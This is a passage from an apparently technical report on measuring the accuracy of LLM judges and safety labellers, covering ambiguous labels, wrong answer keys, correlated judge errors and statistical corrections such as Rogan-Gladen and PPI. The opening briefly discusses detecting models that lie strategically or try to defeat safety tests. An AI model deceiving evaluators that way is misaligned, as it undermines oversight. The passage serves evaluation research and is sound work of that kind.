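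Evaluators could take on the more modest task of detecting statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. Such examples are easier to produce, and they would include any strategic lie. The evaluator still has to establish what the model believes and decide whether fiction counts. Smith and colleagues see more promise in agents that act as well as talk, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. Even then, evaluators may have to investigate each case carefully to tell whether the agent was following a plan or responding by reflex.

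The existing labels are still useful. A chatbot that misleads its users does harm whether or not it intends to, and developers can measure and reduce that behaviour without settling what the model believes. But a detector's score on these labels is not good evidence that the detector would catch a model trying to defeat a safety test.

### When careful raters disagree

Some items have no single right label even for a person who knows all the facts. "You people never learn" may be abuse if the target is an ethnic group, or teasing if it is the fans of a losing football team. A rater who sees only the sentence could reasonably call it toxic or not toxic. Judges also disagree when they define harm differently, but here a single definition can allow both answers.

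*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases where more than one label is reasonable. Evaluators usually make each human rater choose one label, treat the most common choice as the truth, and pick the LLM judge that agrees with it most often. The paper compares this "forced choice" method with one that lets raters mark every label they consider reasonable (a *response set*).

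Forced choice, which makes raters pick a single label, discards information that adding more raters can't restore. Suppose 40 of 100 raters call a comment toxic and 60 call it not toxic. All 100 may think only their own answer is reasonable. Or half of the 60 may think either answer would do, in which case 70 raters consider "toxic" a reasonable label. The forced-choice results are the same in both cases, but a website that removes anything most raters could reasonably call toxic should keep the comment in the first case and delete it in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people choose, forced choices reveal which labels raters consider reasonable only if the instructions tell raters what to do when several labels fit.

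This can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong judge. Suppose 30 of 100 comments could reasonably be labeled either "toxic" or "not toxic", and human raters who have to choose call all 30 "not toxic". Judge A accepts the same labels as reasonable as the humans do for all 100 comments, but calls the 30 unclear ones "toxic" when it has to choose, so it agrees with the human labels on 70 comments. Judge B calls the 30 unclear comments "not toxic" but mislabels seven of the 70 clear ones, so it agrees on 93. The evaluator picks judge B, although judge A makes no mistakes on the clear comments and could follow any rule the evaluator gave it for the unclear ones.

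The published version of the study compared nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and relevance. Guerdan and colleagues report that judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. An earlier version, with eight models, shows how this happened for toxic comments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with the forced-choice labels, and Mistral Small came seventh. But Mistral Small was the best judge by response sets, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions about which comments to remove were 30% less consistent with people's decisions than Mistral Small's were.

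The choice also affects estimates of how common something is, such as an attack success rate. In a test of summary fluency, one forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but using GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

These figures depend on an assumption about human raters. The datasets contained only forced-choice human ratings, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the response sets. They varied the chance that a rater who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, using a range taken from the judges' behaviour. For fluency, that chance ran from 0.10 to 0.53 across the judges. The 31% is therefore the worst case in a simulation, not a typical loss. On one of the other tasks, the usual method picked the best judge. Still, the judges clearly broke ties differently, and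 it would be surprising if people matched all of them.

Correcting for a judge's error rates doesn't solve this problem. To calculate sensitivity, an evaluator needs to know which comments are truly toxic, and unclear comments have no true answer. Judge A in the example has a specificity well below 1 against forced-choice labels only because it breaks ties differently from the raters. A correction would adjust its results to match the raters' way of breaking ties, which nobody had chosen as the right one.

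The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters exactly when to use it. If forced-choice ratings already exist, evaluators can ask raters to label a small number of items with both a forced choice and a response set. In the simulations, 100 such items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item. The person who uses the judge then has to make a policy decision about how to treat unclear items.

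### Matching the spread of human opinion

Disagreement between people can also make a model look miscalibrated when its probabilities match their opinions. Suppose 60% of people would call each comment in a test toxic, and a model gives each one a 60% probability of being toxic. If the reference label is the majority view, every comment counts as toxic, so the model's accuracy is 100%. Its average confidence is 60%, so its ECE is 40 points and it looks badly underconfident. Temperature scaling would push its confidence towards 100%, and its probabilities would no longer match human opinion.

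Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* and propose comparing the model's probabilities with the distribution of human answers on each item. One measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If people split 60–40 and a model assigns probabilities of 90% and 10% to the same answers, the distance is 0.3. They applied their measures to a dataset in which 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from another.

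The large number of raters matters because, with only five per item, the observed split would differ from a true 60–40 split by 17 points on average, and even a perfect model would appear far off. With 100 raters, the average difference falls to about 4 points. Few safety datasets have anything like that many ratings per item. The result also depends on who the raters are, since people from another country or age group might split differently on the same comment.

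For factual questions, human opinion is usually the wrong target. If 70% of people believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, a model calibrated to human opinion would give Sydney a probability of 70%, even though the capital is Canberra. In the earlier experiment with photographs of animals and vehicles, recalibrating a model on people's labels made it better at predicting people's answers but worse at predicting what the pictures showed.

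A count of votes can't show whether a 60–40 split comes from reasonable differences of interpretation or from 40% of the raters making a mistake. To investigate, evaluators can ask the raters for reasons, or show them the missing facts and see whether they change their answers. Harm labels often involve both kinds of disagreement. A chemist can overrule a majority on whether a recipe for a poison would work, because that is a question of fact, but no expert has comparable authority on whether a joke about poisoning is offensive.

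### When the model knows more than the labeller

Experts also make mistakes, and these can lower a very capable model's score more than the model's own mistakes do. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics with checkable answers. GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right. Each problem is worth 2 percentage points, so five wrong reference answers could have cut that score to 88%.

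*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examined 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam on which a model's answers had been marked wrong. It attributed 86 of these results to faults in the benchmark, four to grader errors and eight to model errors. Dropping the 86 questions raised the average accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol from 47% to 79%. The higher figure may be a little too high, because the audit covered only rejected answers. Reviewers also found faults in 30 of the 50 expert-written questions about condensed matter in CMT-Benchmark, and correcting them raised the same model's average from 61% to 87%.

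Wrong references have a different effect on weak and strong models. Let e be the share of questions whose reference answer is wrong. On those questions, let a be the share that the model answers correctly, and b the share on which it makes the same mistake as the reference. The model loses credit for the former and gains it for the latter, so

measured accuracy − true accuracy = e × (b − a)

A model that learned from the same textbooks as the labellers, and understands no more than they do, will often repeat their mistakes. In that case b is larger than a and the model's score is too high. As models become better than the labellers, a rises and b falls, until the score is too low. The table gives an invented example in which 10% of the references are wrong.

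| | Older model | Newer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right where the reference is right | 70% | 97% |
| Right where the reference is wrong (a) | 20% | 85% |
| Same mistake as the reference (b) | 50% | 5% |
| True accuracy | 65.0% | 95.8% |
| Measured accuracy | 68.0% | 87.8% |

The true improvement is 31 points, but the measured improvement is 20. A developer who counted wrong answers as hallucinations would report a hallucination rate of 12.2% for the newer model, nearly three times the true rate of 4.2%.

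Wrong labels can also make a human expert look more accurate than a better model. Suppose 10% of the questions have wrong labels, and another human expert answers 95% of the remaining questions correctly but repeats the labeller's mistake on 60% of the mislabelled ones. The expert would score 91.5%, while a model that never made a mistake would score 90%.

A judge can also be less capable than the model it grades. In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) describe Omni-MATH-2, a hand-checked version of a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, with 4,181 problems that have exact answers. They graded models' answers with Omni-Judge, the judge made for the original set, and with the newer GPT-5 mini. When experts examined cases in which the two judges disagreed, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of them. So even with a correct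 answer key, a judge that can't recognise an equivalent answer may hide real differences between models. The comparison doesn't show how often both judges made the same mistake.

If there is no reference answer, the measured failure rate can be too high or too low. A weak judge may reject a correct argument it can't follow, or accept a wrong one because it can't find the flaw. Suppose a strong model makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 answers, and a judge rejects ten of those wrong answers and 38 correct ones. The measured failure rate would be 4.8%, close to the true 5%, but about four in five of the rejected answers would be correct, and the judge would have missed 40 of the 50 mistakes.

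A trusted set doesn't help if its labels come from people who make the same mistakes as the answer key. The two would agree, so the estimated error rates would be close to zero and the correction would leave the score as it was. But checking a specific objection is often easier than finding the right answer unaided. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), six models reviewed short programs, some with deliberate faults. By the original labels, the models wrongly rejected 20.3% of the correct programs when they also had to explain the fault and suggest a fix.

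Many of those programs were not correct. For one of the three sources of programs, the published checking code defined its tests but never ran them. Some programs also appeared many times, so a single wrong label counted repeatedly against the models. Farrag ran better tests, then looked for inputs that would make the rejected programs fail. This exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed the first audit. With the labels corrected, the false rejection rate was 5.9%.

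Even someone who would never have noticed one of these defects can confirm it by running the program on the failing input and seeing the wrong result. But Farrag searched for such inputs only for programs that a model had rejected, so a defective program that all six models accepted would still be labeled "correct".

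## Can labelling errors be estimated without any true labels?

Labelling errors can sometimes be estimated without any true labels. If several imperfect labellers make their mistakes independently, the pattern of agreement between them shows how accurate each one is. The method goes wrong when labellers share many mistakes, as language models do, because shared mistakes get counted as evidence of accuracy.

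### How agreement reveals accuracy

Suppose labellers A, B and C each mark the same responses as harmful (+1) or harmless (−1). Half of the responses are harmful. A is 90% accurate, B 80% and C 70%, and each is as accurate on harmful responses as on harmless ones. The evaluator sees only the marks and wants to estimate the three accuracies.

A and B agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02), so they agree on 74% of responses and disagree on 26%. If the evaluator multiplies their marks on each response, agreements give +1 and disagreements give −1, so the average product is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. The same calculation gives 0.32 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C.

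Let *a* be twice a labeller's accuracy minus one, which here is the same as Youden's index J. When errors are independent, the average product for a pair of labellers equals the product of their *a* values:

a(A) × a(B) = 0.48
a(A) × a(C) = 0.32
a(B) × a(C) = 0.24

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves a(A)² = 0.64, so

accuracy of A = (1 + √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24)) / 2 = 0.90

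*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen et al., 2020) uses this formula to estimate the accuracy of many labellers, three at a time. The formula assumes that the labellers are independent given the true label. Among truly harmful responses, for example, B must be no more likely to make a mistake when A has made one. The labellers must also be better than chance on average, because three labellers with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree as often as A, B and C do.

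With 1,000 responses, the estimate for A would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. More responses would reduce it, and adding them takes little work because nobody has to check them.

### Why one or two labellers are not enough

A single judge that marks 22% of responses as harmful might be perfect, or every response it flagged might be harmless. Two labellers who agree on 74% of responses might be 90% and 80% accurate, 100% and 74% accurate, or both about 85% accurate.

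The problem gets harder when sensitivity and specificity differ, because each labeller then has two unknown error rates. The share of positive items is also unknown. With two labellers, there are five unknowns but only three independent observed frequencies: how often each labeller says "positive", and how often both do. With three labellers, there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies, which is just enough to estimate the unknowns.

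Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate the error rates of two tests without knowing who has the disease. They apply both tests to two groups with different disease rates and assume that each test has the same error rates in both groups. The results give six independent proportions from which to estimate six unknowns (four error rates and the share of sick people in each group).

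They tried it on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. The groups were 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 from the Missouri State Sanatorium. From the test results alone, they estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and Tine 3.1%. In 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, Mantoux had missed 3.0% of cases and Tine 3.3%.

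Hanada and Futami use the same idea for their noise-corrected calibration error when only two people have labelled each item. They split the items into two groups by the predictor's score. A safety evaluator could similarly compare two judges on responses to plain requests and to jailbreaks. But each judge's error rates would have to be the same for both kinds of response, and the studies of jailbreak judges found that accuracy varies considerably from one attack to another.

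### From patient records to labelling programs

The standard method for larger groups of labellers comes from Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). They wanted to measure errors in patients' records when nobody knew the true entries. Their method estimates a full error table for each labeller, so it can handle more than two categories and labellers who favour particular answers.

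The calculation alternates between estimating each item's true category and estimating each labeller's error rates. It can start by treating the majority answer for each item as the truth, then counting how often each labeller gives each answer to items of each true category. It uses these error rates to better estimate the probability that each item belongs to each category, then uses those probabilities to make better estimates of the error rates. It repeats these steps until the numbers stop changing.

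The result can differ from a majority vote. Suppose A calls a response harmful while B and C call it harmless. These marks would occur with probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 if the response is harmful, and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 if it is harmless. Because A is more accurate, the marks are almost equally probable in either case, despite the two-to-one vote.

In Dawid and Skene's data, five anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) reanalyses these ratings and reports that the original calculation tends to be overconfident. That calculation gives a 98% probability that one patient belongs in category 2, while a version that allows for uncertainty in the error tables gives 62%.

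The data may also contain shared errors. One anaesthetist rated every patient three times, several weeks apart, and the method treats these as three independent ratings. In Pullin and colleagues' analysis, that anaesthetist ranks as the most accurate of the five in three of the four categories. This ranking may be correct, but a rater who makes the same mistake three times pulls the estimated truth towards that mistake and so looks more accurate than they are.

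*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to weak labels, which come from rules of thumb written as short programs called labelling functions, such as a keyword search or a database lookup. A *label model* estimates each function's accuracy from how often it agrees or conflicts with the others, and uses those estimates to give each item a probability of being positive. A classifier then trains on those probabilities.

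Estimating labelling errors without true labels works well for building training sets. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) reports that classifiers trained on such sets came, on average, within 3.6% of the performance of classifiers trained on large hand-labelled sets. Evaluation needs more accurate labels, because a classifier can learn a useful rule from labels that contain too many errors to measure rare harm.

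### What shared errors do

Suppose A and B now tend to make the same mistakes. Their accuracies are still 90% and 80%, but they are both wrong on 7.5% of responses instead of 2%. They now agree on 85% of responses, so their average product rises from 0.48 to 0.70. C's errors remain independent, so the other two averages stay at 0.32 and 0.24. The table shows the accuracies the formula gives.

| Labeller | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when A and B share errors |
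| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 86% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 67% |

The formula gives too high an accuracy estimate to the two labellers who share mistakes and too low an estimate to the independent one. It also makes the probabilities attached to the combined labels far too extreme. When A and B outvote C, which happens on 28.5% of responses, the label model assigns their answer a 99.5% probability of being right, but it is right in only 82% of those cases.

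The problem can't be detected from the marks. If A, B and C really were independent labellers with accuracies of 98%, 86% and 67%, they would produce each combination of votes exactly as often as they do now. Collecting more responses would make the estimates more precise, but they would still be wrong.

### How often do language models share errors?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on two leaderboards. On HELM, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Picking among the wrong options at random would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

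Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Faulty answer keys may explain part of the overlap between accurate models. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as agreeing on a wrong one. HELM's questions came from MMLU, where Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of questions contain an error. Those faulty questions could account for about half of the apparent mistakes of a model that fails 12% of the questions. Faulty keys are a much less plausible explanation for the overlap between weak models, because most of their mistakes are real.

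*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found, in a comparison of 130 models, that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. Nine models then judged free-text answers from 39 others without seeing the reference answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Models more similar to the judge also tend to be more accurate, which explains some of the correlation. With accuracy held constant, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge.

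Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge from a different company is independent of the model under test.

The most direct test of a panel of judges is by Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 items was the most common answer among 100 people. Kohli measured how much independent information the panel contained with a formula from survey statistics:

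effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.2. Even with an unlimited number of judges at that correlation, the result would be only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Their unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time. On some requests, the safety judges in Schwinn and colleagues' study also agreed almost unanimously and were mostly wrong.

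Some of the overlap in Kohli's main test probably comes from the items rather than the judges. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed, and only 179 of the 1,000 items had at least 80% of people on one side. On many of the others, a judge could be marked wrong for giving a reasonable minority answer. But the effective number of judges rose only to 2.7 on the 179 clearer items. It was 2.0 on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the reference labels don't come from a divided vote.

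Dawid and Skene's method was less accurate than a majority vote on the main dataset (70.7% compared with 72.0%), slightly more accurate on one other, and about equal on the remaining two. Kohli suggests that the method misjudges error rates when judges are highly correlated, as we would expect from the example with A, B and C.

### What medicine learned

Medical researchers have used these methods, which they call *latent class analysis*, for decades because many diseases have no perfect test. Walter and Irwig report that about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test used no well-defined gold standard (a trusted reference).

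Researchers have repeatedly worried about the assumption that errors are independent. Torrance‐Rynard, in *Effects of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic test performance*, found that dependence between tests often causes only a small bias in the estimates. The bias can be more serious when the disease is rare and the tests produce many false alarms, as in population screening.

Suppose a model is tested for a rare harm, and 100 of its 10,000 responses are harmful. Three judges flag all 100, but because of an odd phrase they also all flag the same 400 harmless responses. They pass the rest. Since the judges agree on every response, a label model would estimate that 5% of responses are harmful and that the judges make no errors. The true rate is 1%, and four in five of the flagged responses are false alarms.

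A deeper criticism is that the hidden class the method finds may not be the disease. The method divides people into two groups so that the tests' remaining disagreements look like independent errors. Any property that all the tests respond to can produce such a division.

Pullin and colleagues analyse another dataset in which five dentists looked for tooth decay using only X-rays. If decay doesn't show up on the X-ray, all five dentists will call the tooth healthy, and the method will classify it as healthy too. The method can estimate how well each dentist spots teeth that look decayed on an X-ray, but not how many decayed teeth X-rays miss, including any among the 1,880 that all five dentists called healthy.

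The tuberculosis example has the same weakness. Hui and Walter wrote that it is reasonable to assume independence for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, but they compared two skin tests that both detect a reaction to proteins from the bacterium. People can react because of an old infection that never made them ill, so the fitted class may be "people who react" rather than "people with tuberculosis". Their comparison with confirmed patients can't show which it is, because it measures how many sick people the tests miss but not how many healthy people they flag.

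Safety judges could fail in the same way if they all respond to whether a model refused. Suppose 400 of 1,000 responses comply with a harmful request, but only 150 of those contain anything useful. Three judges each detect compliance with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, and their errors are independent. The method would recover those values for all three judges and report a harmful rate of 40%. But if the evaluator wants to count useful harmful answers, the true rate is 15%, and each judge's specificity is about 0.69 because it flags most of the 250 compliant but useless answers.

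### Can the method be rescued?

A label model can include the shared errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) reports that most methods for combining crowd workers' labels still assume that the labels are independent given the true label, and proposes a model that allows dependence between judges. In data programming, users can declare which labelling functions depend on each other. Fu and colleagues' method then avoids groups of three labelling functions that contain a dependent pair.

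Modelling dependence between labellers' errors requires more labellers. *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* puts the minimum at four tests (here, labellers) under classical statistics. With fewer, the estimates depend heavily on what the researcher assumed about the tests beforehand.

Even four labellers may not show *which* of them share errors. Add a labeller D to the example, with an accuracy of 75% and independent errors. The evaluator can now estimate A's accuracy from three different groups of three. The groups that include both A and B give 98%, but A, C and D give 90%. This shows that some labellers are not independent. Two explanations fit all the votes equally well, however:

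| | A and B share errors (true) | C and D share errors (false) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of A | 90% | 98% |
| Accuracy of B | 80% | 86% |
| Accuracy of C | 70% | 67% |
| Accuracy of D | 75% | 71% |

The false explanation only requires C and D to be wrong together on about 11% of responses instead of 10%. To choose between these explanations, the evaluator needs some knowledge of the labellers, such as that A and B are versions of the same model.

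Another response is to choose labellers that work in different ways. Using models from different companies doesn't seem to be enough. In Kohli's panel, errors were only slightly more correlated within a company than between companies, and each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each company lowered the effective number of judges to 1.9. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

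A program that runs the code, a person with relevant expertise and a language model are more likely to make different mistakes. The three labellers also have to be reasonably accurate. If C were right only 55% of the time, the average product for B and C would be 0.06. With 1,000 responses, an ordinary sampling error could halve it, and the formula would then put A's accuracy above 100%.

The most reliable remedy is to obtain some true labels. *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (Maia Polo, Maity and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research showing that the success of weak supervision often depends on having some high-quality labels. To address this, it uses a label model to bound a classifier's accuracy, but the bounds still depend on the label model being right.

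A small random sample is enough to expose a large error like the one in the example. If A really were 98% accurate, it would make three or four mistakes on 200 responses, but a reviewer who knew the true labels would find about 20. In the compliance example, though, the reviewer would have to check whether each answer was useful, not just whether the model had refused.

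## How far can a small set of trusted labels correct a noisy score?

An evaluator who has true labels for a few hundred responses can use them to correct a judge's score on thousands more. This works best when the judge is accurate and the trusted labels cover responses from the model being evaluated. For rare harms, the judge often adds little to the trusted labels. Correcting a score with judge error rates measured on another model's responses can even make a comparison less accurate.

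### Inverting the formula

The earlier formula for a judge's measured rate, p = (1 − q0) + J·θ, can be solved for the true rate. Subtracting the false-alarm floor, 1 − q0, and dividing by J gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges.

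In the earlier example of rare harm, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 reported a harmful rate of 3.87%. The formula gives (0.0387 − 0.03) / 0.87 = 0.01, the true rate of 1%.

If the evaluator had put the specificity at 0.96, the floor would be 4%, which is more than the judge reported, and the formula would give a harmful rate of −0.15%. At a specificity of 0.98, it would give 2.1%. An error of one percentage point in the specificity can therefore double the estimate or make it negative. Even testing the judge on 1,000 truly harmless responses would determine its specificity only to within about one percentage point either way.

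The same method works for more than two grades if a full table of error rates replaces q0 and q1. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that sorted 1,000 papers into six grades and overused the middle ones. It put 312 papers in a grade whose true count was 250. With 200 trusted labels, the corrected count averaged 265, but its standard error was 12, compared with 2 for the uncorrected count.

### How wide the interval should be

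Dividing by J also magnifies random errors. For a judge with a J of 0.5, every error in p or q0 doubles, so the variance is four times as large. At a J of 0.1, it is 100 times as large. Lee and colleagues give the full variance as

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J²

Here n is the number of responses that only the judge has labelled, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of truly negative and truly positive items in the trusted set. The first term shrinks as the judge labels more responses, but the other two shrink only when people label more items for the trusted set.

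Suppose the rare-harm judge has labelled 10,000 responses. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, the 95% interval for the harmful rate would run from about 0.6% to 1.4%. If the evaluator estimated the error rates from 300 harmless and 300 harmful responses with trusted labels, the interval would run from zero to 3.2%. An evaluator who treated these estimates as exact would report the narrower interval, which is about a fifth as wide as it should be (before cutting off negative values).

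Lee and colleagues' interval adjusts for small trusted sets by adding one success and one failure to each count. A judge with no false alarms on 20 harmless responses therefore gets a specificity of 21/22, or 0.95, instead of 1. In their simulations with 200 trusted labels, the 95% interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. An ordinary interval around the uncorrected score almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors canceled out.

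Their paper also works out how to divide the labelling effort. If the judge is fairly accurate, the interval is shortest when

m0 / m1 ≈ (1/p − 1) · √((1 − q0)/(1 − q1))

For the rare-harm judge, the ratio of harmless to harmful labels is about 14, so 600 labels should cover roughly 559 harmless responses and 41 harmful ones. This reduces the standard error to 0.85 points, from 1.14 with an equal split. When harm is rare, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which can be estimated only from harmless responses. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten items of each kind first to get rough error rates for the formula. An evaluator has limited control over the mix, because nobody knows which responses are harmful until someone has read them.

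If people instead labeled 600 randomly chosen responses and counted the harmful ones, without using a judge, the standard error would be 0.41 points, less than half that of the best split.

Lee and colleagues derive when the corrected judge does better than human labels alone. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, J must be at least 0.71, and even then the judge helps only when the true rate is not too close to 0% or 100%. With both at 0.95, the true rate has to lie between about 6% and 94%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. None was accurate enough, although the stronger ones came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

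### Starting from the human average

The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses the trusted set only to measure the judge's accuracy. It does not use the share of responses in that set that people labeled harmful, which is the most direct evidence a random trusted set provides. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses that share.

Suppose a model has given 10,200 responses, and people read a random 200 of them. They find 44 harmful, or 22%. The judge flags 48 of the same 200, or 24%, but only 22% of the other 10,000. The trusted sample probably contains slightly more harmful responses than usual, since the judge also flags more there. PPI therefore lowers the human figure by the difference between the judge's two rates:

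22% + (22% − 24%) = 20%

A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the difference by a weight, λ:

estimate = human rate on the trusted set + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate on the trusted set)

With λ = 0, the judge has no influence. The best value depends on how much more often flagged responses are harmful than unflagged ones. In the trusted set, 40 of the 48 flagged responses were harmful (83%), as were 4 of the 152 unflagged ones (3%), so each extra flag predicts about 0.8 more harmful responses. Lowering that figure slightly to account for sampling error in the judge's flag rate on the other 10,000 responses gives a λ of 0.79 and an estimated harmful rate of 20.4%.

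*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the Rogan–Gladen estimator has the same form, with λ = 1/J. The best λ is a difference between two probabilities, so it can't exceed 1. PPI always uses 1, and Rogan–Gladen uses more than 1 unless the judge is perfect. This explains why PPI++ has the smallest variance in large samples, followed by PPI and then Rogan–Gladen, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves.

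The table applies the variance formulas to two judges from earlier examples, with random trusted sets and 10,000 further responses. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| Method | Harmful rate 20%, 200 trusted labels | Harmful rate 1%, 600 trusted labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels only | 2.8 | 0.41 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.0 | 0.84 |
| PPI | 1.8 | 0.73 |
| PPI++ | 1.6 | 0.37 |

When harm is common, Rogan–Gladen, PPI and PPI++ all improve on using the human labels alone. When only 1% of responses are harmful, Rogan–Gladen and PPI are both worse than using the human labels alone. At that rate, only 23% of the responses the judge flags are harmful, so the best weight for the judge's labels (λ) is about 0.22, and PPI++ improves on the human labels alone by only a tenth.

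The paper also tests the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each trusted set contained 10% of the votes, or 41 to 49. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals for the win rate averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI, and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen, which is most of the 100-point range.

The comparison doesn't include an estimate from human labels alone. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 votes would give an interval at most about 26 points wide, slightly narrower than the PPI++ intervals. The judges probably added very little, since their J values were only 0.14 to 0.46.

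Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen despite its larger variance, because it still works when the trusted set and the test set have different rates of harm. Suppose the evaluator reuses a trusted set in which half of the responses are harmful. The rare-harm judge would flag 46.5% of them, which is 3.5 points too low, so PPI would add 3.5 points to the judge's 3.87% on the test set, giving an estimate of 7.4%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 1%, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity had not changed. PPI++ is therefore the better choice when people can label a random sample of the responses under test. An evaluator who has to use labels from another set needs Rogan–Gladen and a reason to believe that the judge's error rates are the same on both sets.

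*Noisy but Valid* (2026) compares similar methods for certifying that a model's failure rate is acceptably low. In most experiments on SafeRLHF, a dataset with safety labels, PPI certified safe models more often than a test that used estimates of the judge's error rates. PPI did not beat a test that used the judge's exact error rates, which evaluators don't have in practice.

### When the judge's error rates are known only within limits

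An evaluator may have too few trusted labels to measure a judge's error rates well but enough to rule out extreme values. The method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the trusted set to calculate limits on the judge's error rates. Keeping the error rates within those limits, it looks for the combination of harmful rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that makes the observed labels most probable, both in the trusted set and in the larger set that only the judge has labelled.

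By default, those limits contain the error rate with 75% probability, assuming every rate was equally likely before the labels were seen. For example, if the judge raised no false alarms on 20 harmless responses, the method restricts the judge's estimated false-alarm rate to between about 0.6% and 9.4%. This prevents an estimate of perfect specificity based on a small, lucky sample. The limits tighten as more trusted labels are added.

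The limits on the error rates make the estimate less variable, but they introduce some bias when the true rates fall outside them. Shen and colleagues analyse the simpler case where the evaluator fixes each error rate at a single value. If those values are slightly wrong, the resulting bias remains no matter how many responses the judge labels, so the method helps most when labels are scarce. By their formula, when 1% of responses are harmful, a mistake in the false-alarm rate causes 99 times as much bias as an equal mistake in sensitivity.

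On SafeRLHF, with Llama 3.3 70B judging the much weaker Alpaca-7B, the method's mean squared error was about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods, roughly the improvement expected from 10% more trusted labels. A version that groups responses by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group lowered the error by more than 30% when trusted labels were scarcest. The theory doesn't cover the limits used in these tests, because those limits come from the same trusted labels as the estimate.

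### A correction that made the comparison worse

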